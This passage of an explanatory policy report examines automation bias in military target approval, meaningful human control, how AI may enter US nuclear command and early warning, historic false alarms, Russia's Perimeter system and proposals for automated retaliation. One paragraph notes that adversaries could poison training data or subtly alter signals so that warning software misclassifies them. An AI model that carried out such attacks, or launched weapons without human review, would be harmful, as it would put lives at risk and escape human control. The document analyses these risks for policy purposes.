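Hawley warns against blaming the operators. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully fix the problem or cover it in training. Over two decades, engineers had automated more of the work, and the crew's job had gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, but their training still consisted largely of rote drills. In 2006, the Army tested new software and a new coordination centre meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace.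 Simulated shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common, partly because the test unit's training had the same faults as before.

### People who reject correct advice

Operators can also make the opposite error and reject a machine's correct output, which can be just as deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

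The West Point study reports that people rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the study counts correct advice as rejected whenever the person did not change their answer. Its totals roughly equal the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people whose first answer was already right. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so such cases could explain most of the supposed rejections. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

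A person and a machine can do worse together than either would alone. Suppose that in 100 cases the software would be right 90 times and the officer 80 times. Both are right in 72 cases, only the software in 18, only the officer in 8, and neither in 2. If the officer settled every disagreement correctly, the pair would get 98 right. If the officer tossed a coin each time they disagreed, the pair would average 85, fewer than the software alone. But suppose the officer overrules the software in 14 of the 18 cases where only the software is right, and defers to it in 5 of the 8 cases where only the officer is right. The pair then gets 79 right (72 + 4 + 3), one fewer than the officer alone.

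The officer can do this badly only by being confident in the wrong cases. For example, they might trust their own eyes when a decoy looks familiar but defer to the software when a civilian vehicle looks strange.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Training** may help approvers catch errors. In the West Point study, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. But the researchers did not assign people to training at random, and they surveyed the civilians three years before the cadets. The difference also remained after they adjusted for knowledge of AI, which did not predict errors by itself. Something else about cadets may explain it, such as how the academy selects them or how seriously they took the task. The content of training also matters, since the Patriot crews' training taught them to trust the machine.

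**Displayed uncertainty** means showing the approver how likely the software is to be wrong. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, so they used information about reliability. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Both descriptions applied to the adviser as a whole, but an officer would need to know which particular targets are doubtful.

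Explanations are a related remedy. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed explanations closed the gap between human and AI advice. This helps only if people become more willing to approve correct recommendations but not wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made users check the output themselves, while simplistic or overly demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

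A second reviewer helps if they make different mistakes from the first. If 10% of nominations are wrong and two independent reviewers each catch half the errors, 2.5% of all nominations would be wrongly approved. If the second reviewer misses exactly the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 5%, the same as with one reviewer. The F/A-18 case was close to this, since three groups of operators made the same mistake. A second reviewer with a different source of information is probably more useful than several who watch the same screen.

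**Limits on pace** give the approver more time to review each target. The Tornado case supports them, because the radar track would probably have corrected itself given a longer wait, but none of the experiments above compared fast and slow reviews of the same targets. Extra time is most useful when new information is likely to arrive.

**Withheld recommendations** require the officer to make a judgement before seeing the machine's. The aircraft experiments worked this way, which may be one reason why wrong advice persuaded so few people, but the researchers did not test showing the advice first. The method is also hard to apply to a system built to find targets nobody has noticed. A headquarters could still give reviewers unlabelled raw images for a random sample of cases. It could also add known false targets to the queue, which would measure c directly.

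### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for a standard that requires more from a human approver than a signature. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, but states have not agreed on a definition. Most proposed definitions require that a person understands the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough to foresee what the attack will do, and can limit or stop it.

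The main disagreement is about when a person has to exercise this control. One view is that someone must assess each attack at the time. Another is that people can exercise control in advance by testing the weapon, choosing the kinds of target and limiting the area and duration of its search. The second view would allow a warship's defensive guns, which few governments want to ban even though no sailor could assess twenty incoming missiles one by one. But it could also permit a drone that searches a busy road for an hour, if someone set the limits beforehand.

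The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which appears in the Pentagon's directive. This wording lets the required level vary with the weapon and the situation. Its defenders argue that "control" suggests a person steering every weapon by hand, which would rule out systems that save lives. Critics reply that almost any level can be called appropriate. The wording also affects states' military interests, since a government that expects jamming or a shortage of operators would lose more from a strict rule than a government with few drones would.

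A strict rule would also be hard to verify, because an inspector can check whether a weapon has an approval button but not whether the person pressing it looked at the evidence.

States have found it easier to agree that automation bias is a problem than to set standards for human review. Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 draft from talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A separate political declaration, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce the risk. Neither provision sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that approvers must be able to catch.

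## How nuclear command works and where AI enters it

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he or she may have ten minutes or less to decide after learning of a missile attack. The information the president receives in that time depends on hundreds of people and a great deal of software. The armed forces use the term nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for the people, sensors, procedures and links that govern nuclear forces. The American system has more than 200 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of a workshop of 30 specialists.

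NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use, and that nobody can ever use them without that order. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls this the "always/never rule". The two aims can conflict, because a change that makes a retaliatory launch more certain may also make a mistaken one easier.

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) runs American nuclear operations and leads work on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Admiral Richard Correll has commanded it since December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, made most of the command's best-known statements about AI.

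### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

Suppose Russia launches a long-range missile from a silo toward a target in the United States. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. The military does not publish times for the separate stages, so the table gives rough estimates for a 30-minute flight, in line with what former officers and analysts have said publicly.

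| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust |
| 1–4 | Warning crews assess the signal and report how confident they are |
| 4–10 | Officers open a conference and bring in the president |
| About 10 | Ground radars pick up the warheads |
| 10–20 | The president hears the options and decides |
| 20–23 | The Pentagon issues the order and sends it to the forces |
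| 23–25 | Missile crews authenticate the order and launch |
| 30 | The first warheads land |

Ten minutes is a generous estimate of the time a president would have to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, leaving about three minutes for the decision if the first assessment and the launch took as long as in the table.

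This deadline applies only if the United States wants to launch its land-based missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them. Hays describes two other options, waiting for the first nuclear explosions or waiting until the attack is over. The United States deliberately does not say which it would choose. Submarines at sea would probably survive the attack, so a president who waited could still retaliate.

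### Detecting the launch

Satellites, radars and analysts provide early warning by detecting and assessing a possible missile attack. The satellites sense heat. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England cover the shortest routes over the Arctic, and others detect missiles from submarines. American practice requires indications from sensors that measure different physical effects, such as heat and radar reflections, before leaders treat a warning as confirmed. Hays notes that a satellite warning alone might still be enough to wake the president.

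Radar cannot confirm satellite alarms equally well in every direction. The United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, so a satellite alarm about an attack from the south could be harder to confirm. Some analysts worry about missiles or gliding weapons that approach from that direction.

Early warning was already partly automated in the 1950s, when SAGE, an American air-defence network, used large computers to track bombers. The first missile-warning radars filtered cluttered echoes automatically, and satellites of the 1970s recognised missile exhaust by its infrared signature. Engineers wrote the rules for this software, so the same input always gives the same output and someone can trace why. Machine-learning software instead derives patterns from examples, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular result.

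Missile warning still relies mainly on rule-based software. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a technical primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe how this software identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) likewise calls the existing systems semi-automated.

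Machine learning for sensor analysis is mostly in research and trials. The Space Force is exploring its use to distinguish real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, and the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with software that picks out missile trajectories from clutter. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes a stronger claim, that AI is increasingly entering the systems that predict a launch before it happens. Such a prediction would be much weaker evidence than a hot exhaust plume, because a missile crew preparing for an exercise can look much like one preparing for war.

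### Assessing the attack

The warning data goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), an American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. If its crews cannot quickly dismiss the signal, officers hold a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. The first assesses the warning. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference coordinates the response and brings in the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and STRATCOM. A final conference oversees the sending of any orders.

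The best-known example of newer AI at this stage is Pathfinder, which NORAD was using by 2021. Mishra and Reiner report that it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data previously sat in separate systems. Combining it helps operators notice and compare threats, but declaring that a missile attack is under way is a separate task.

In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, suggests going further. AI could compare a new signal with records of past launches and quickly add intelligence about the other side's readiness or submarine patrols. No public evidence shows that NORAD does this.

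Specialists disagree about whether AI is already part of NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop placed it in early warning and signals processing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3. They seem to define AI differently. The workshop counted "classic" AI, which follows programmed rules, and by that standard AI entered nuclear warning in the 1950s. Shanahan probably means newer systems. Pathfinder is still hard to reconcile with his view, unless it counts as a system next to NC3 rather than inside it.

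Modern AI is entering nuclear command slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues on cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Much of the American system is also too old to run modern AI. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll listed AI integration alongside NC3 modernisation, but this doesn't establish that the AI will go into NC3.

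### Choosing a response

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, called the "football", that holds the war plans and secure communications equipment. The president proves their identity with codes on a card and picks from a list of prepared options. To make this decision, the president relies mainly on a paper binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook.

Long asks at what point improving the binder would turn it into an adviser. The same pages could appear on a tablet, then with three-dimensional displays, then with links to databases, which would change how fast the president finds a fact. The software could next offer information that the president seemed to want but had not asked for, and finally recommend options with their advantages and drawbacks. These last two steps would influence which facts and options the president considers. Long thinks each step is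 potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the one before.

STRATCOM has said that it wants AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with people in control. In October 2024, Cotton said that his command was developing decision-support tools in which humans lead. A month later, in an example quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he said that if a president asks for something new, STRATCOM might need a couple of hours to work out how to do it, and that he would like to return with options in a couple of minutes.

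This is a plan to speed up the drafting of options that are not already on the list. It would matter most in a crisis that lasted for days, because a president with ten minutes would presumably choose a prepared option. Faster drafting could help a president who wants something smaller than the standard plans, but it could also give the president an option before anyone has properly examined its consequences.

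Machine learning already has an indirect role in planning. According to Long, the agency that analyses American satellite imagery uses machine learning for much of the initial sorting, and much US targeting, both nuclear and conventional, relies on that imagery. Planners also use older modelling software, for example to choose routes for bombers.

It is unclear whether large language models have any role inside NC3. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop thought the models might be suitable for training, simulations and war games, though the risks are poorly understood. Separate experiments have examined how such models behave in simulated crises.

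### Sending the order and maintaining the system

If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre turns the order into a short encrypted code called an emergency action message and sends it over several routes at once. Radio and satellite links reach the bombers and missile crews. Submarines stay submerged, so aircraft trailing very long antennas send them low-frequency signals that pass through seawater. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they hold, and at least two people must act together. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that require a further code. Commanders can recall a bomber after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable a long-range missile once it has been launched.

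One of the military's main ideas for AI is to have it choose the route for the message. At a 2025 symposium, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that signals may go in 100 directions and that an operator cannot know which paths an enemy has compromised. He wants AI to find the fastest and most secure one. He also said that a human must stay in the loop because the data may be corrupt. A person can check that the right message has arrived but, by Neuman's account, cannot judge the route the software has chosen.

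Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it could accidentally cut key decision-makers out of a conversation. Long sees less danger in it, particularly for restoring links after an attack has damaged the network. He is more worried about a proposal to have software reassign targets during a nuclear attack. If one missile failed at launch, the software would decide whether to send another at the same target and leave a different target uncovered. Even if the president had authorised the overall strike, perhaps no one would have reviewed the revised plan.

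Maintenance is the least controversial use. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the symposium that AI could analyse past data to plan repairs and upgrades before equipment breaks down, and Mishra and Reiner describe predictive maintenance as one of AI's existing support roles in this field. Long thinks better tracking might also prevent mistakes like those of 2007, when the US Air Force mishandled nuclear weapons and components. A wrong forecast about an antenna usually wastes only money or time, and a technician can check the forecast by inspecting the antenna.

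### Other nuclear states

The American sequence is the best documented, and other countries differ from it in ways that affect how much time leaders have to decide. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines, and each new prime minister writes "letters of last resort" that tell the captains what to do if they lose all contact with the government. There is no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Because a British submarine should survive an attack on Britain, the prime minister has less reason to act on a warning within minutes.

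Russia has its own satellites and radars, and its president, defence minister and chief of the general staff all have nuclear briefcases. It also inherited Perimetr, a semi-automatic retaliation system. China has traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which left little need for a fast decision. However, the Pentagon believes China is building the satellites, radars and procedures to launch on warning. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile fired by one could reach the other within minutes, perhaps before a second sensor had confirmed the launch.

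### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. Warning crews checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. Officers had opened the first of the conferences but never moved on to a missile attack conference, according to the government records that Hays cites.

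On 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber headquarters showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing and did not match those at other command posts, and the sensors had again detected no missiles. The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other headquarters. This equipment constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to show that the links worked, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The same thing happened three days later.

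The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor error. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he later said he had not been sure. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the attack. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a report of five missiles, so it is uncertain how close the world came to war.

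Each alarm ended because somebody checked it against information that the fault had not affected. In 1979 and 1980, the faults were in equipment that handled the data after it left the sensors, so people could check the raw sensor data. Petrov could not rely on that check because the satellite data itself was wrong. His best evidence was the argument that a real attack would begin with more missiles, which would be less reassuring today if a government expected its enemy to begin with only a few weapons.

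Software trained on pictures of sunlit clouds might have rejected the 1983 signal, but someone would first have had to know that sunlight could cause false alarms and collect such pictures.

### How much one alarm proves

The base-rate formula for drones that search a road also applies to missile warning, where attacks are far rarer than the targets those drones look for. In an invented example, the probability of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. Even with a sensor this accurate, about 91% of alarms would be false.

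Over 100 million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a particular alarm is real is therefore 990 out of 10,990, or about 9%.

A second sensor with the same error rates would make alarms more reliable if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 980 of the 1,000 attacks would trigger both sensors, but the second would give a false alarm on only about one of the 10,000 days when the first did. If both sensors give an alarm, the chance that it is real is therefore 980 out of 981, or 99.9%. However, waiting for both means missing about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

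This large gain depends on the sensors' errors being independent. The table shows what happens if the second sensor repeats some of the first one's false alarms, for example because the same reflection or faulty computer affects both.

| Share of false alarms repeated because of a common fault | Days with two false alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | About 100 | 91% |
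| 10% | About 1,000 | 49% |
| 50% | About 5,000 | 16% |
| All | About 10,000 | 9% |

A second sensor that repeats every error of the first adds no protection against false alarms. If it repeats even 1% of them, double false alarms become about 100 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Real equipment has sometimes done worse than the hypothetical sensor, whose rate of one false alarm in 10,000 days amounts to one every 27 years. The American system had three serious false alarms within seven months in 1979 and 1980.

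The result also depends heavily on the political situation. If a crisis raises the probability of an attack that day to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor is 91% likely to be real. Leaders who overestimate the danger would therefore give too much weight to an alarm they would rightly doubt in a quiet week.

### Fusion software and the lack of real attacks

AI that combines sensor data can preserve or destroy the benefit of a second source. If the software displays the satellite and radar results separately, the crew can see whether they agree. But the software may also use the satellite's track to decide where the radar should look and how faint an echo counts as a detection. This helps the radar find real warheads, but it also makes the radar more likely to confirm a missile that the satellite falsely detected. If the software then reports a single probability of attack, the crew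 cannot tell that the radar result depended on the satellite's.

If three hundred sensors feed one faulty program, every screen can show the same error, as happened with the exercise data in 1979. A sensible precaution is to let crews see the raw data and contact the radar stations without going through the fusion software. Two AI models that check each other also need separate training data, since a gap in shared examples could make both fail in the same cases.

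Long's proposal to add intelligence about the enemy's readiness raises a similar problem. The software would adjust its estimate of the probability of an attack before assessing the alarm. This is the right calculation if the intelligence is good, but if the software mistook an exercise for preparations for war, it could turn a weak signal into a confident warning.

Nobody has data on a large nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Developers have recordings of test launches and space launches, so they can train software to recognise a rocket. They have to rely on simulations to train it on what hundreds of rockets, decoys and jamming would look like together, or how an enemy would behave in the hour before an attack. Machine learning often performs worse when conditions differ from those in its training data, as they would in a real nuclear attack.

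The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, engineers would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm. They can shorten the test by replaying old sensor data, but that data does not include faults that arise later. Updating the software also makes the earlier record less informative.

### More time and better warning, against new ways to fail

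Hays gives the main argument for AI in early warning, which is that clearer data would let leaders confer for longer, and with more people, before they had to decide. Better sensor analysis could prevent errors like the 1983 alarm. Long adds that people already rely on semi-automated assessments that produce false alarms, and he judges the extra risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest". That is plausible if AI adds a check to the existing system, but less so if it replaces one of the sources that now check each other.

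AI would probably gain the president little time. If it cut the first assessment in the table from three minutes to one, the president would have 12 minutes instead of ten. A policy of waiting until after the first explosions would remove the deadline, but would risk losing many land-based missiles and perhaps the president. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop pointed out that leaders can gain decision time in several ways without AI, and knew of no agreed American method for comparing them.

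Leaders might not get to use the extra minutes either. Participants in the same workshop warned that fast analysis could encourage fast decisions. At the organisation's roundtable in February 2026, a panelist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. But Neuman called speed "probably the most critical thing" about AI in the next generation of NC3. Speed is useful for checking a signal or delivering a message, but a president gains no obvious benefit from deciding sooner than the missiles' flight time requires.

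The opacity of neural networks is a particular problem when there is so little time to decide. In 1979, a crew could check with a radar station whether any missiles had been detected and understand the answer. An officer who receives a 97% probability of attack from a neural network has three minutes to find out how the network produced that figure, which its developers might not be able to work out in three months. Hays recommends software whose reasoning people can follow step by step, and outside teams that try to break it. He concedes that explanations become harder as AI becomes more capable.

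An enemy could also attack the software by slipping misleading examples into its training data, or by making small changes to a signal that a person would not notice but that cause the software to misclassify it. Older NC3 equipment is hard to attack this way, partly because it is closed and partly because the military certifies it through a long, formal process. New networks of many small satellites, some of them commercial, could survive an attack better than a few large ones. But Hays notes that many newer sources lack military certification, and that nobody has settled how much weight their data should get in a nuclear warning.

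People may trust AI output too much, and this automation bias is likely to be worse in a crisis that nobody has experienced before. Operators can also lose the skill to assess raw data if they rarely need it. Shanahan is most concerned about AI that leaders don't know they are relying on. For example, an analyst in an ordinary intelligence office might use a language model to summarise reports on Russian troop movements. The summary goes into a briefing and influences a judgement about Russian intentions, which then reaches the president's advisers with no indication that AI was used. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

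His concern also points to a weakness in rules that cover only NC3. Even if a government kept machine learning out of every warning computer and launch centre, AI could still change how likely its leaders think an attack is. With the invented figures above, leaders who raised their estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would judge a single-sensor alarm 91% likely to be real, up from 9%.

One cautious approach would be to let AI flag reasons to doubt an alarm but never raise one by itself. Such a system could have flagged that the signal Petrov saw resembled sunlight on clouds, and an error when there was no alarm could not have created one. The drawback is that an attacker would then try to make a real launch look like sunlight. That risk may be more acceptable for a country with submarines at sea, because it could still retaliate after a delayed warning, whereas a false warning could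 lead to war.

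## Automatic nuclear retaliation and the pledges of human control

A nuclear attack could leave a country's submarines and many of its missiles intact but kill everyone with the authority to use them. An enemy that believed it could prevent retaliation this way might be more willing to attack. A government can reduce that temptation by making sure retaliation does not depend on its leaders' survival. It can give officers authority in advance or leave written orders, as British prime ministers do. It can also build a machine that retaliates automatically.

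*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. The danger is that an officer may start a war on their own initiative. A machine would not, but it would follow its program even in situations its designers had not foreseen.

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a largely automatic system often called the "Dead Hand", because its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* dates the system to 1985. The best-known description comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, whom Wired interviewed in 2009.

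By his account, Perimeter stays mostly dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the sensors detect one, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and 15 minutes to an hour pass with no further sign of an attack, it shuts down. If the links are down, it passes launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. They can launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to missiles across the country.

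None of this requires AI, since an engineer could write the whole procedure as a short list of if-then rules.

### How much the duty officers decide

David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, says in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that the Soviets designed a fully automatic version but had second thoughts and built a semi-automatic one instead. It leaves the decision to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes him as writing that the officers could launch the command rockets only if they had advance permission, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and no remaining communications.

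Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described a more automatic system in 1993. The Independent reported his claim that sensors would activate the rockets by themselves once the Kremlin had sent a coded instruction. Blair also pointed to a test on 13 November 1984, when US intelligence saw a communications rocket and a long-range missile launch 40 minutes apart. The test suggests that the rocket could fire a missile remotely, but it does not show who or what would launch the rocket in a war. Blair later called the system semi-automatic.

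Former Soviet officials contradict one another as well. The contractor BDM interviewed them for the Pentagon, and its study appears in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. General Varfolomei Korobushin said the system would launch all missiles automatically. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party adviser on defence, said it was operational by the early 1980s but not completely automatic. Two others said the leadership had rejected automatic launch, and one of them said it did so on Korobushin's advice. If the Soviet Union rejected a fully automatic design and then built one with duty officers, as Hoffman says, that would explain much of the disagreement, but not Korobushin's account.

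It is also unclear how much freedom the officers have. If their orders are to launch whenever the conditions hold, the sensor readings in effect determine whether they launch. If they may wait and look for another explanation, they could recognise a false alarm, as people did in 1979 and 1983, and not launch. But they would have to judge this after losing contact with almost everyone who could tell them more.

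The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was operational. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, has since said that Russia improved it, though Warrior Maven notes that it isn't clear what he meant. There is no public evidence that the system uses modern AI.

Perimeter may have reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to respond to a false alarm. Yarynich argued that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This benefit didn't depend on the enemy knowing about Perimeter, but deterrence did, and the Soviet Union kept the system secret. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost if You Keep it a Secret!* (2009) takes its title from a line in *Dr. Strangelove* that makes this objection.

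### The proposal for an American version

In 2019, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own dead hand. They wrote that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike, and that an attack might cripple American nuclear command before the president could order retaliation. They suggested "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", so that no enemy could hope to win by striking quickly.

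The problem they describe is real, but their solution may be riskier than Perimeter. To respond before an attack disables the command system, software would have to act on warning data, while Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. The exercise data that appeared on American screens in 1979 could have triggered such software, but it could not have produced the ground tremors or radiation that Perimeter's sensors detect.

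Critics also doubt that anyone could train such a system well, given the lack of data on nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mainly information that confirmed their fears, and its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983. VRYAN only advised people, but an automatic launch system with the same bias could have launched missiles.

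An enemy might also hack the system, either to prevent retaliation or to provoke a war between two rivals. In war games with military officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

Even researchers who expect AI to strengthen deterrence mostly reject automatic launch. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see benefits in using AI for early warning, wrote in 2021 that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making". The United States also has other ways to make sure it can retaliate after a strike on its leadership. Its submarines would still have their weapons, so it mainly needs to ensure that somebody can send them an order. More airborne command posts or a longer list of people authorized to order a launch could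 help.

### When automation would lower the risk

Suppose a is the yearly probability of a nuclear attack without automation, r is the share of those attacks that automation would deter, and f is the yearly probability that the automatic system launches by mistake. Automation lowers the yearly risk of nuclear war only if

a·r > f

In a hypothetical example, the probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and automating retaliation would deter half of such attacks. Automation would then prevent one war every 20,000 years on average, so it would reduce the number of wars only if it launched by mistake less often than that. To show this from experience with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 60,000 years of operation without a false launch.

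They would have to estimate f by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. Suppose a government switches on a system like Perimeter during a crisis in one year out of ten. In each crisis, there is a 1% chance that the sensors wrongly report a nuclear explosion, a 5% chance that the links to the leadership fail, and a 50% chance that the duty officers launch if both happen. The table shows the yearly risk of a false launch.

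| Design and assumption | Yearly risk of a false launch |
|---|---|
| Duty officers decide, independent failures | 1 in 40,000 |
| No duty officers, independent failures | 1 in 20,000 |
| Duty officers decide, one cause misleads the sensors and cuts the links | 1 in 2,000 |

The officers halve the risk of a mistake, and they probably weaken deterrence very little, because no attacker could count on all of them refusing to launch. That is a good argument for the semi-automatic design over a fully automatic one. However, the system becomes 20 times as dangerous if a single event can both shake the seismic sensors and destroy the communication links, as a large conventional strike on a command centre could.

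Near misses are a poor guide to f because they are few and hard to reconstruct. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which draws on declassified documents, still finds differences between accounts of what happened. The values of a and r are even less certain, because nobody can count the attacks that a threat deterred. If leaders would otherwise launch on a false warning, the calming effect that Yarynich described should also count in favour of automation.

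### Whether people believe an automatic threat

A government might also automate its weapons to win a confrontation that it started. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a leader might make a suicidal nuclear threat more believable by leaving a computer to carry it out.

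Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In the non-automated version of this threat, people would carry it out. In the automated version, AI would launch the weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants who read the automated version were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

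The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 adults, with about half reading each nuclear version. Each version included a sentence stating outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second study, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 adults and left out that sentence. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order.

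The explicit nuclear threats worked better than the vague one. In the first study, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. The table compares the automated threat with the non-automated one.

| Measure | 800 adults | About 1,060 adults | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO defies Putin | 12 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
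| Support for defying Putin | Lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

The result for MPs matters most because they are closest to such decisions. They did not find the automated threat more credible, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The evidence is thin, since a difference of nine percentage points is only about ten MPs.

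The public's answers raise a problem for the steering-wheel argument. A threat gives people a reason to obey only if obeying makes them safer. In the first study, automation raised the expected chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 points if NATO defied Putin, but it also raised the expected chance of an accidental strike by about 13 points even if NATO obeyed, so the benefit of obeying hardly changed. People may have become more cautious simply because the whole situation seemed more dangerous.

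The experiments also assumed that everyone knew the system was on. A real leader would struggle to prove this, since an enemy could suspect a hidden off switch. The scenario involved a threat made to protect an invasion, so the results are weak evidence about whether a dead hand would deter a nuclear first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are not a reason to adopt such systems.

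### Poseidon

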